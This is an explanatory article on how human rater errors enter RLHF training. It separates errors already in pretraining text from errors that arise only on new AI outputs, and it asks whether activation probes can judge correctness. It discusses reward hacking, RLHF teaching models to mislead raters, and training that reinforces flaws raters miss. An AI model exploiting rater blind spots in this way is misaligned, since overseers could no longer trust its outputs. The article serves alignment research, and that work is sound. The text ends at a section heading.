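# Rater errors that arise only with new AI outputs, and whether a model's internal representations can catch them

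## How human ratings train a model and how its internal representations are read

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on people called raters to judge what the models produce. A rater reads one answer and records whether it is right, or reads two side by side and records which is better. Developers use these verdicts to measure and train the model, so a mistake that raters make often enough can shape the model. Some rater mistakes repeat beliefs that people wrote down long before any model existed, while others arise only because nobody had judged that kind of output before. As a model processes an answer, it computes many numbers that may carry information about whether the answer is correct. Some researchers hope to use those numbers to judge correctness when raters fail. Whether that would work better for the new mistakes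 than for the old ones is an open question.

### From text prediction to human ratings

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers gather a very large body of mostly human-written text, the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's parameters so that, given the tokens so far, it puts more probability on the token that came next. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if many people write the same false sentence, the model gets better at predicting it.

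The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model adds the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some unrelated facts about calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops.

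Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and worked in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
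2. The model produced several answers to each prompt and the contractors ranked them. With about 33,000 prompts of this kind, the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model, now called the policy, answered 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

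The prompts in the third stage had no human labels. Developers can send the new policy's answers back to raters and repeat the last two stages, but in this case most of the comparisons came from policies trained only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues also stated that the model learned mostly the preferences of their own contractors and researchers.

The reward model turns an answer into a single number. As Lambert describes the usual construction, developers take a language model and attach a small linear "head" that converts its final hidden state (the numbers in its last layer) into a score $r$. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the scores:

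$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the first is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the rater did prefer it, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The truth of an answer affects the loss only to the extent that raters prefer true answers.

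Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that the policy may otherwise exploit the weaknesses of a badly specified reward model, which is known as reward hacking. RLHF is now only part of the training process. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses answers that can be checked for correctness, as in much of mathematics. This method needs no rater, but it works only for tasks where someone can write a check that covers everything that matters.

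### Correctness, verdict and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that casual descriptions of RLHF conflate. This section uses the paper's notation.

- True correctness, $R^*$, is what the developers actually want. Experimenters approximate it with a gold label, which comes from a full set of tests or from experts without a time limit.
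- The rater's verdict, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what an individual person concludes, typically under time pressure.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number that the optimization raises. It is a cheap automatic imitation of the rater, most often a reward model.

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming tasks. In a pilot study, their raters mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore set $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and to 0 otherwise, while $R^*$ required it to pass every test, an average of 34 per problem.

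One of the problems in their study shows how the three come apart. People queue for a ticket that costs 25 roubles, each holding a single bill of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money. Can the clerk serve everyone in order and always give change? Here is a short program, written for illustration, that gets this subtly wrong:

```python
def can_serve(queue):
    a = b = 0              # 25s and 50s in the till
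    for bill in queue:
        if bill == 25:
            a += 1
        elif bill == 50:
            a -= 1
            b += 1
        elif a >= 3:       # a 100: give back three 25s
            a -= 3
        else:              # or one 25 and one 50
            a -= 1
            b -= 1
        if a < 0 or b < 0:
            return "NO"
    return "YES"
```

The program gives three 25s as change when it could give a 50 and a 25, and later runs short of 25s. For the queue "25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 100, 50", it returns "NO", although a clerk who gave out the 50 could serve all seven people. It returns the correct answer for short queues such as "25, 25, 50" and "25, 100".

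| Case | $R^*$ | $R^{\text{human}}$ | $R^{\text{train}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program above; the rater tries three short queues | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The program above; the rater happens to try the queue of seven | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A repaired program; the rater works out the queue of seven by hand, makes the same slip with the 25s and rejects the right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each quantity is either yes or no, so they cannot all differ in a single case, but any two can. Two gaps separate the training reward from the truth. Imitating raters better narrows the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$, but not the gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$. A reward model that predicted the first rater perfectly would still reward the faulty program.

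The usual measure of that second gap is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Suppose raters judge 100 programs, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and accept 54 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 12/40, or 30%. After more training, the model again writes 60 correct programs and 40 wrong ones, but raters now accept 54 and 22. Approval has risen from 66% to 76% with no gain in correctness, because the false positive rate has risen to 55%.

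### Activations and probes

A language model computes in layers. At every token position it holds a list of numbers, thousands of them in current models, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running total the residual stream in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for patterns across the whole list.

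In a loose sense, a model represents a property such as "this answer is correct" if its activations differ systematically between inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it. Barez and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a pattern a feature only if it predicts the concept and changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They also allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

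The standard tool for reading a property is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a second, separate classifier that takes a model's intermediate representations as input and predicts some property from them. The recipe in *LUMOS* (2026) is typical for correctness. The experimenters pair each question with one right and one wrong answer, run each pair through the model, and record the activations at the last token. For every layer they fit a logistic regression that predicts "right" or "wrong", then keep the layer that does best on held-out questions. The probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ plus a constant,

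$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

and the fitting chooses $w$ and $b$. The language model stays frozen throughout, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) specifies for its own probes.

An even simpler way to get the weights is to subtract the average activation of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) does this with fifty labelled examples. In an example with only two numbers per activation, two right answers have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two wrong ones have (1, 0) and (−1, 2). The averages are (2, 2) and (0, 1), so the direction is (2, 1). Multiplying each activation by these weights and adding the results gives the right answers scores of 7 and 5 and the wrong ones 2 and 0. The midpoint between the two groups' average scores is 3.5. A new answer with activations (2, 0) scores 4, just above the midpoint, so the probe classes it as right.

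Experimenters usually grade a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, which still requires information about which answers are right. Unlike AUROC, the false positive rate depends on the threshold for accepting an answer. Accepting everything above 0.5 lets through one of the three wrong answers, while accepting only scores above 0.65 lets through none. Both thresholds reject the right answer that scored 0.4.

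### What a good score does and does not establish

A high AUROC shows that the probe separates the examples, but not which property it uses to separate them. The probe may also have memorized its training data. Belinkov reviews a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who refit the probe on randomized labels. A flexible probe may still do well, but linear probes tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, which is one reason to prefer them.

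The choice of training examples can also leave it unclear what a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this for a truth probe fitted only on cases where the model is expected to answer truthfully. The true answer and the answer the task prescribes are the same in all of these cases, so no amount of such data can show which one the probe detects. On cases where the task prescribes a false answer, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly 1. A correctness probe fitted on easy answers that raters judge correctly has the same problem, because "correct" and "a rater would accept this" coincide there too.

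Probes also fail under more ordinary changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that probes for truth did not generalize to negated sentences. *Correctness Is a Direction* reviews Orgad and colleagues' finding that such probes transfer between similar tasks but not between very different ones.

Activation patching is one way to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter runs the model on an input that has the property, copies the part of the activations that the probe reads, and inserts it while the model processes an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses what the probe found. Probing and patching results can differ in either direction. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports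 that a probe can read the count accurately from final-layer activations even though patching them changes nothing. It also reports that patching middle-layer activations can flip the prediction even though a probe recovers little of the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise finds that many features a probe relies on help it read the property but do not drive the model's behaviour.

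*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a statement is true from the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B, and concludes that a model can determine the truth early on and still output something false. The probes show that the information is present in the middle layers, but not that the model uses it. This may not matter for detecting errors, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, a monitor only needs the information to be there.

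### A reward read from inside the model

If activations carry information about correctness, a developer could train on it. The policy produces an output, a probe reads the "correct" concept from the activations, and the probe's score becomes $R^{\text{train}}$, so no rater has to judge that output. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses such a system to reduce false factual claims.

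This method has much in common with ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is already a language model with a linear read-out on its hidden state. But in ordinary RLHF developers retrain the whole network to predict raters' preferences, whereas a probe leaves the network unchanged and can only detect what it already represents. Probes still need labels. Prasad and colleagues fitted theirs to verdicts from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. The hope is that a limited number of trustworthy labels is enough to locate a concept in the network, and that the probe then also works on outputs that have no trustworthy labels.

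If the probe detects correctness, it should give the ticket program a low score, even though the program handled all three of the rater's short queues correctly. If it instead detects what a rater would accept, it will give the program a high score, and the policy will learn to write more programs like it.

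## Which rater errors the training text contains and which it cannot

A rater who approves the ticket program after trying three short queues has made a mistake, and most other raters with as little time would make it too. What a developer can do about it depends on how many people would make the same mistake, and on whether anyone had already written it down. Those two questions separate three classes of error:

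- An *individual error* is peculiar to one rater or one occasion, such as a misread line. Averaging over raters reduces it.
- A *corpus error* is a mistaken belief or judgement that many people share and that the pretraining text already states. TruthfulQA, a set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, collects beliefs of this sort.
- A *new-output error* is a systematic mistake about a kind of output on which the pretraining text records no verdicts, right or wrong.

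The three-way division and its labels are this reference's own, not established terms.

### What more raters can fix

Suppose that each of nine raters gives the wrong verdict on 30% of outputs and that their mistakes are independent, so that one rater's slip makes another's no more likely. The developer goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least five of the nine slip on the same output, which has probability

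$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{9-k}\approx 0.099,$$

or about 10%. With 25 raters the figure drops below 2%.

If each rater still errs on 30% of outputs, but all raters err on the same ones, the majority also errs on 30%, even with a thousand raters. Real teams presumably fall between these two cases. If all raters err on the same 20% of outputs, and each errs independently on 12.5% of the rest, each rater's error rate is again 30%, while the majority of nine errs on slightly more than 20%.

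A majority vote will usually get a particular output wrong if more than half of the people who might rate it would get it wrong. For example, if an output fools each rater independently with probability 0.7, a majority of nine gets it wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater.

Agreement between raters is a poor measure of quality when raters can share mistakes. Two raters who err independently 30% of the time agree on only 58% of outputs (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%), while two who share all their mistakes agree on every output. A developer who measured quality by agreement would prefer the raters who share their mistakes, although their majority verdict is wrong three times as often.

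### Are rater errors just noise?

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) discusses the errors that human raters share, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If the errors follow a pattern, the best predictor of human ratings is one that has learned the pattern, and it will correctly predict high scores for outputs that cause people to err. He concludes that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

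Zack M. Davis presents a reply to this in *and all the shoggoths merely players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that a neural network can learn to read handwritten digits even when its training data contain twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings would do anything worse than slightly reduce performance, but admits that the digit result might not carry over.

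In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At the noisiest setting, about 11 in 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. A network trained on this data still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

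This works for the same reason that nine independent raters are more accurate than one. Random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, so out of 101 labels, each wrong digit gets about 10 and the right one gets about 11. That small margin is enough if there is enough data, and noisier labels require more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one.

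Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured some wrong digits over others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. At that point you can't tell from the labels which digit is correct, and beyond it a network that learns its labels well should learn the wrong digit. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues prove a matching limit for noise spread evenly over $K$ classes. Given unlimited data, certain networks still reach the best possible accuracy if the probability of noise is below $(K-1)/K$. A rater who answers "right" or "wrong" uses two classes, so the limit is one half, as it is for the vote.

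Rater errors can depend on the particular output being rated, unlike the label errors in the MNIST experiments. There, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. If raters accept 30% of 100 wrong programs, the effect on a reward model depends on how those errors are distributed. If each program has the same 30% chance of acceptance, a reward model with enough data will learn to rate all 100 as wrong. If raters always accept the same 30 because short tests can't expose their bugs, the model will learn to rate programs like those 30 as right.

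Rolnick and colleagues also assume that wrong labels come from a random process, not an adversary. This assumption is less plausible in RLHF, even if nobody intends any deception. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, Tyre observes that rater feedback discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 wrong programs, and raters reject 980 but accept 20 that share a hidden bug. In a fixed dataset, this is an error rate of 2%. But in RLHF, those 20 are the only wrong programs that earn a reward, so training pushes the policy to write more programs with that bug.

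Wentworth treats that feedback loop as a separate problem from item 20. When Tyre asks why a reward model that is "a little off" should be catastrophic, Wentworth replies that a reward model can be a little off everywhere without much harm. He worries that human ratings are wildly wrong in many regimes, and that the word "bias" obscures this.

The label-noise results are therefore reassuring about individual errors but worrying about shared ones, since a network that learns the majority label will learn the majority's mistake. This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's claim, but not the second half, about the deaths, which he derives from perfect learning and perfect maximization. None of this affects Simplicia's broader complaint that the outcome depends on how training works in practice.

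Some human errors can still be detected. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, put realistic human mistakes into crowdsourced datasets and fine-tuned pretrained models on the labels. They ranked held-out examples by loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Checking the highest-loss examples first found label errors better than more complicated methods did. The technique should work less well for mistakes that raters make consistently, because the model will have learned to predict them.

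### What has to be new

Averaging can't separate corpus errors from new-output errors, since both remain after it. Separating them requires checking the pretraining text. New wording alone doesn't make an error a new-output error, because almost everything a model writes is new as a string of words. If someone renames the variables in the ticket program, perhaps no document contains the result, but a forum reply that explains the original bug explains the renamed version just as well.

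An output is new only if the training text contains no verdict on an output of the same kind, whether or not the exact string appears there. Two outputs are of the same kind if a verdict on one settles the verdict on the other. General advice such as "check the signs" doesn't count as a verdict, because it applies to every calculation without settling whether any particular one is correct.

For any kind of output that raters systematically misjudge, the text may hold the mistaken verdict, its correction, both or neither:

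| Mistaken verdict in the text? | Correction in the text? | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A popular misconception that encyclopedias debunk | Corpus error |
| Yes | No | A false belief that nobody has yet challenged in print | Corpus error |
| No | Yes | A bug that manuals describe and hurried raters miss | None of the three |
| No | No | A flawed proof that nobody has yet reviewed | New-output error |

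Raters' mistake about the bug that manuals describe fits none of the categories. It isn't an individual error, because raters share it, or a corpus error, because nobody wrote the mistaken verdict down. It isn't a new-output error either, because the training text contains the right answer, which a model could recall. For the unreviewed proof, the text contains neither the popular mistake nor the correction, so a model would have to work out the verdict from other things it has learned.

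### Old tricks and old bugs

People have catalogued misleading arguments since Aristotle, and the web has many bad arguments with rebuttals underneath. A model might, for example, defend a wrong answer by attacking a position that nobody holds. That trick isn't new, and the pretraining text includes responses from readers who fell for it and from readers who named it.

The answer that the trick supports may still be new. If the question is about a short story published last month, no earlier text explains what the narrator meant. Spotting the trick shows a reader that the argument fails, but not that the answer is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A rater who accepts a false answer here has fallen for an old trick on a question nobody had judged before. This counts as a new-output error if the developer asked the rater whether the answer is correct, but not if the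 developer asked whether the argument is sound.

Tyre's point about feedback suggests that more unusual forms of persuasion could appear. Raters probably catch tricks they have read about more often than ones they haven't, so training that rewards whatever they miss should favour tricks that nobody has described yet. This is a conjecture, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues tests only one part of it, whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

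Bugs in code are better documented than flaws in arguments. Public version histories pair a broken line with its repair, often with a note on what went wrong. The ticket program fails because it makes change badly, and algorithms courses discuss making change at length. A rater who misses the bug could have found the right rule (give out the 50 first) in many places. This error also falls into the gap in the classification, because raters share the mistake but the training text already contains its correction.

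A bug tracker lists only the bugs that somebody found. If a bug got past every test and every reader, the code containing it looks like working code in the corpus. The more completely a kind of bug fools people, the less they have written about it. Public code therefore helps more with bugs that people eventually catch than with undetected ones, which would matter most here.

### A proof that nobody has judged

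Mathematics provides a cleaner example. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an internal model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in theoretical computer science.

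Someone reading the first proof of an open problem can't look up whether it is correct, and judging it is slow. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of an earlier set of research-level problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Sign errors are among the oldest mistakes in mathematics, and every referee knows to look for them, but that doesn't tell a referee whether a particular line of a new proof has the right sign. The proof therefore counts as new by the test of whether a verdict carries over.

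The withdrawals are evidence that the model made errors, but not that raters approved them. Fakti cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, so nobody may have judged the faulty argument correct. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the fault, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The release is a good example of outputs on which raters can make new-output errors, but it doesn't show how often they do.

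A computer can replace the rater for some of the proofs. OpenAI released many of them in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument, and Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. People still have to judge whether the Lean code proves what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof, so a rater would have been wrong to judge the paper by the Lean check. Hansen thinks the code captures a solution, but not the one in the paper.

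A problem described as "open" may also already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Because a solution can be new to a rater but already in the literature, newness has to be measured against the corpus rather than against what the rater has read.

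A new proof can also contain old ideas. Experts who went through a nearly 250-page paper of results from OpenAI's Astra model told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results built on recent published ideas without properly citing them. Readers may already have judged those ideas, even if nobody had judged how the model combined them.

Raters can make either a corpus error or a new-output error about a new output, because the training text sometimes contains many opinions about a statement but nothing about its proof. On October 26, 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem and which people had long assumed to be true. If the disproof is correct and a rater rejects it because they are sure the hypothesis is true, the rater has made a corpus error. If the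 disproof has a hole and a rater who can't follow page 40 accepts it because everything up to there looked fine, this would be a new-output error if other raters did the same.

### When the text catches up

Training text can also include corrections. Each of the three withdrawn manuscripts now carries a note explaining the gap, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), and Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it posts corrected ones. A pretraining corpus that includes that repository will therefore contain both the faulty proofs and the notes on them. If the corpus also includes praise for a result published before the withdrawal, it contains the mistaken judgment too, so an error that first arose with a new output is now in the training text.

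The same thing happens to knowledge about raters. The "preference learning" directory on Gwern Branwen's website, for example, lists Wen and colleagues' paper "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF." Recent corpora probably contain a good deal of such discussion. Few people had described the mistake of trusting a chatbot's invented citation when raters made it a few years ago, but a model trained today has probably seen many warnings about it.

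The class of an error therefore depends on the corpus and when its collection ended. To test whether a model's activations reveal new-output errors, a researcher needs outputs on which nobody had published a verdict before the model's pretraining text was collected. For a model trained a year later, the same outputs might test only recall.

An error that arises only with new AI outputs can also enter the training text unnoticed. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. If a false proof goes undetected, it will stay in a public repository, other papers may build on it, and later pretraining text will state the false theorem as fact, without a correction.

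## Why judgement learned on human work can fail on model outputs

Raters can't look up the verdict on a new program or proof and rarely have time to check every step, so most rely partly on signs of quality, such as fluent writing, internal consistency, confident detail and the absence of beginners' mistakes. In human work, these signs tend to accompany correctness because the same skill produces both. Someone who can set out a clean eight-step calculation has usually learned how to do it, and a programmer who remembers to handle an empty list has usually thought about the harder cases too.

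A language model's code can show the usual cues of correctness and still be wrong, because a wrong program can resemble the working code in the model's training text as closely as a correct one does. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares the average token probabilities that models gave to programs that passed their tests and to programs that failed. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, the average was typically above 0.90 for both groups, and the gap between them was about 0.01. On another benchmark, some models gave higher probabilities to their failing programs. These probabilities measure how typical the code was for the model that wrote it, which is only a rough guide to how fluent it looks to a person.

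Simple code can mislead reviewers in a similar way. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by human developers and three models. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A reviewer who has learned to associate simple code with safe code will trust it too much. The models' code also had more unused constructs and leftover debugging code, which an attentive reviewer might take as a warning.

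### What selection does to a cue

An invented example shows how much a cue can lose. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones look right to a rater. Out of 1,000 answers, 450 right ones and 150 wrong ones look right, so an answer that looks right is correct 75% of the time. Now suppose training raises the 30% to 70% and changes nothing else. The 450 right answers are now mixed with 350 wrong ones, and an answer that looks right is correct only about 56% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of answers is right, and a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones look right,

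$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{looks right})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Trusting answers that look right used to work well, but it now does little better than chance, even though the rater is no less careful than before.

A rise in overall accuracy can hide this loss. If training also raises the share of right answers from 50% to 80%, an answer that looks right is correct about 84% of the time, which is better than before training. But 80% of all answers are now correct, so an answer that looks right is only four percentage points more likely to be correct than the average answer.

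As Tyre's point about feedback implies, $b$ can rise without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose that when a model can't solve a question, each of its attempts has a 30% chance of looking right. If it makes four independent attempts at each question and a rater picks one that looks right, the rater will find one on $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of the questions the model can't solve. RLHF adjusts the model's parameters instead of choosing among finished answers, and it also rewards correct answers, so it won't necessarily raise $b$ by much. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF raises $b$ with human raters.

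Another possible explanation is that raters fail on model outputs just as they would on equally difficult human work, and models give them more opportunities to fail. People have always missed bugs and believed confident speakers. To test this, a researcher could have the same people judge human errors and AI errors of equal difficulty. If cues learned from human work are misleading raters, they should do worse on the AI errors. Few experiments include that comparison.

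An error that raters make only on new AI outputs can still come from an old weakness in their judgement, as when a new argument uses an old trick. In that case, people have probably written about the weakness and may already know remedies.

### Bugs in model-written code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured how well OpenAI's raters found bugs in code from early versions of ChatGPT. The raters came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals, so the test was more generous than most.

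The researchers used two collections of bugs. For the first, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers. They had to check that a model trained or prompted to criticize code missed each bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't enforce this strictly. Other contractors who reviewed the edited code caught far fewer of the bugs than the models did, even though the selection favoured bugs that models sometimes missed. The second collection contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had already noticed. These were less severe and easier to find.

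Both collections lack the errors that matter most here, which are bugs that a model made and the first rater overlooked. The bugs in the first collection were written by people, and those in the second had already been caught by people.

McAleese and colleagues also looked at answers, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". A model called CriticGPT wrote critiques of many of these answers. When it flagged a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, a second rater judged "flawless" answers without help, and 6% got a similarly poor rating. A second rater working without help would probably have missed some of the problems that CriticGPT found. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers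 only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the contractors.

McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the contractors' poor performance on bugs that people had inserted to short reviews, gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and the difficulty of the tasks, in that order. All three also affect reviews of human-written code, so this part of their work supports the explanation that the errors come from older weaknesses in human review.

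*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured false acceptances directly. In it, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged whether assertions written by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold, and here each one stated what should be true of a function's output. There was one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions.

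The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones (the false positive rate). Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. If half of the assertions are correct, the formula above implies that only about 59% of accepted assertions are correct.

The gap was largest for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. The incorrect assertion keeps every value in the first list that is also in the second, duplicates included, and requires the function's output to equal that list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion builds [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion, while 92% accepted the correct one for the same function.

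Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. A general inclination to accept can't explain everything, because the result was reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82% rejected the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

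In a follow-up, ten more programmers talked through their reasoning. Many compared the parts of an assertion with the parts of the function's description, and Kaufman and colleagues think this helps explain why some errors are hard to see. An assertion can mention everything in the description and still combine the parts wrongly. This fits the cue mechanism, but the experiment had no human-written assertions, so it can't show that people would catch the same errors more often in a colleague's work. The 51% also isn't the rate to expect in everyday work, because the researchers removed trivial and very long assertions.

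### Do people relax when a machine wrote the code?

Reviewers might be less careful with code they know a machine wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by telling 32 software practitioners that a fictional AI tool had written parts of some files. All the code actually came from human projects published before October 2021, and the researchers added some faults and poor style. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

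The participants looked longer at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length in labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled parts no more thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged both by the same criteria. The researchers didn't measure how many faults anyone found, so it's unclear whether the extra attention helped.

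This is evidence against the idea that people relax when they think an AI wrote something. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a Stack Overflow poll in which 46% of developers distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it. But the cue mechanism doesn't depend on trust in machines. A suspicious reviewer can still fail if they only spend longer applying the usual criteria. Khojah and colleagues also couldn't observe the effect of machine-made cues, because people had written all of the code.

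Ordinary code review also supports the older-weakness explanation. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project). ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. The human reviewers had either missed these problems or decided not to mention them.

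Scientific reviewers have similar limits. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of published papers. One remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find a problem that an AI reviewer had reported. Reviewers who don't open the code will miss its bugs whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Solutions trained to convince

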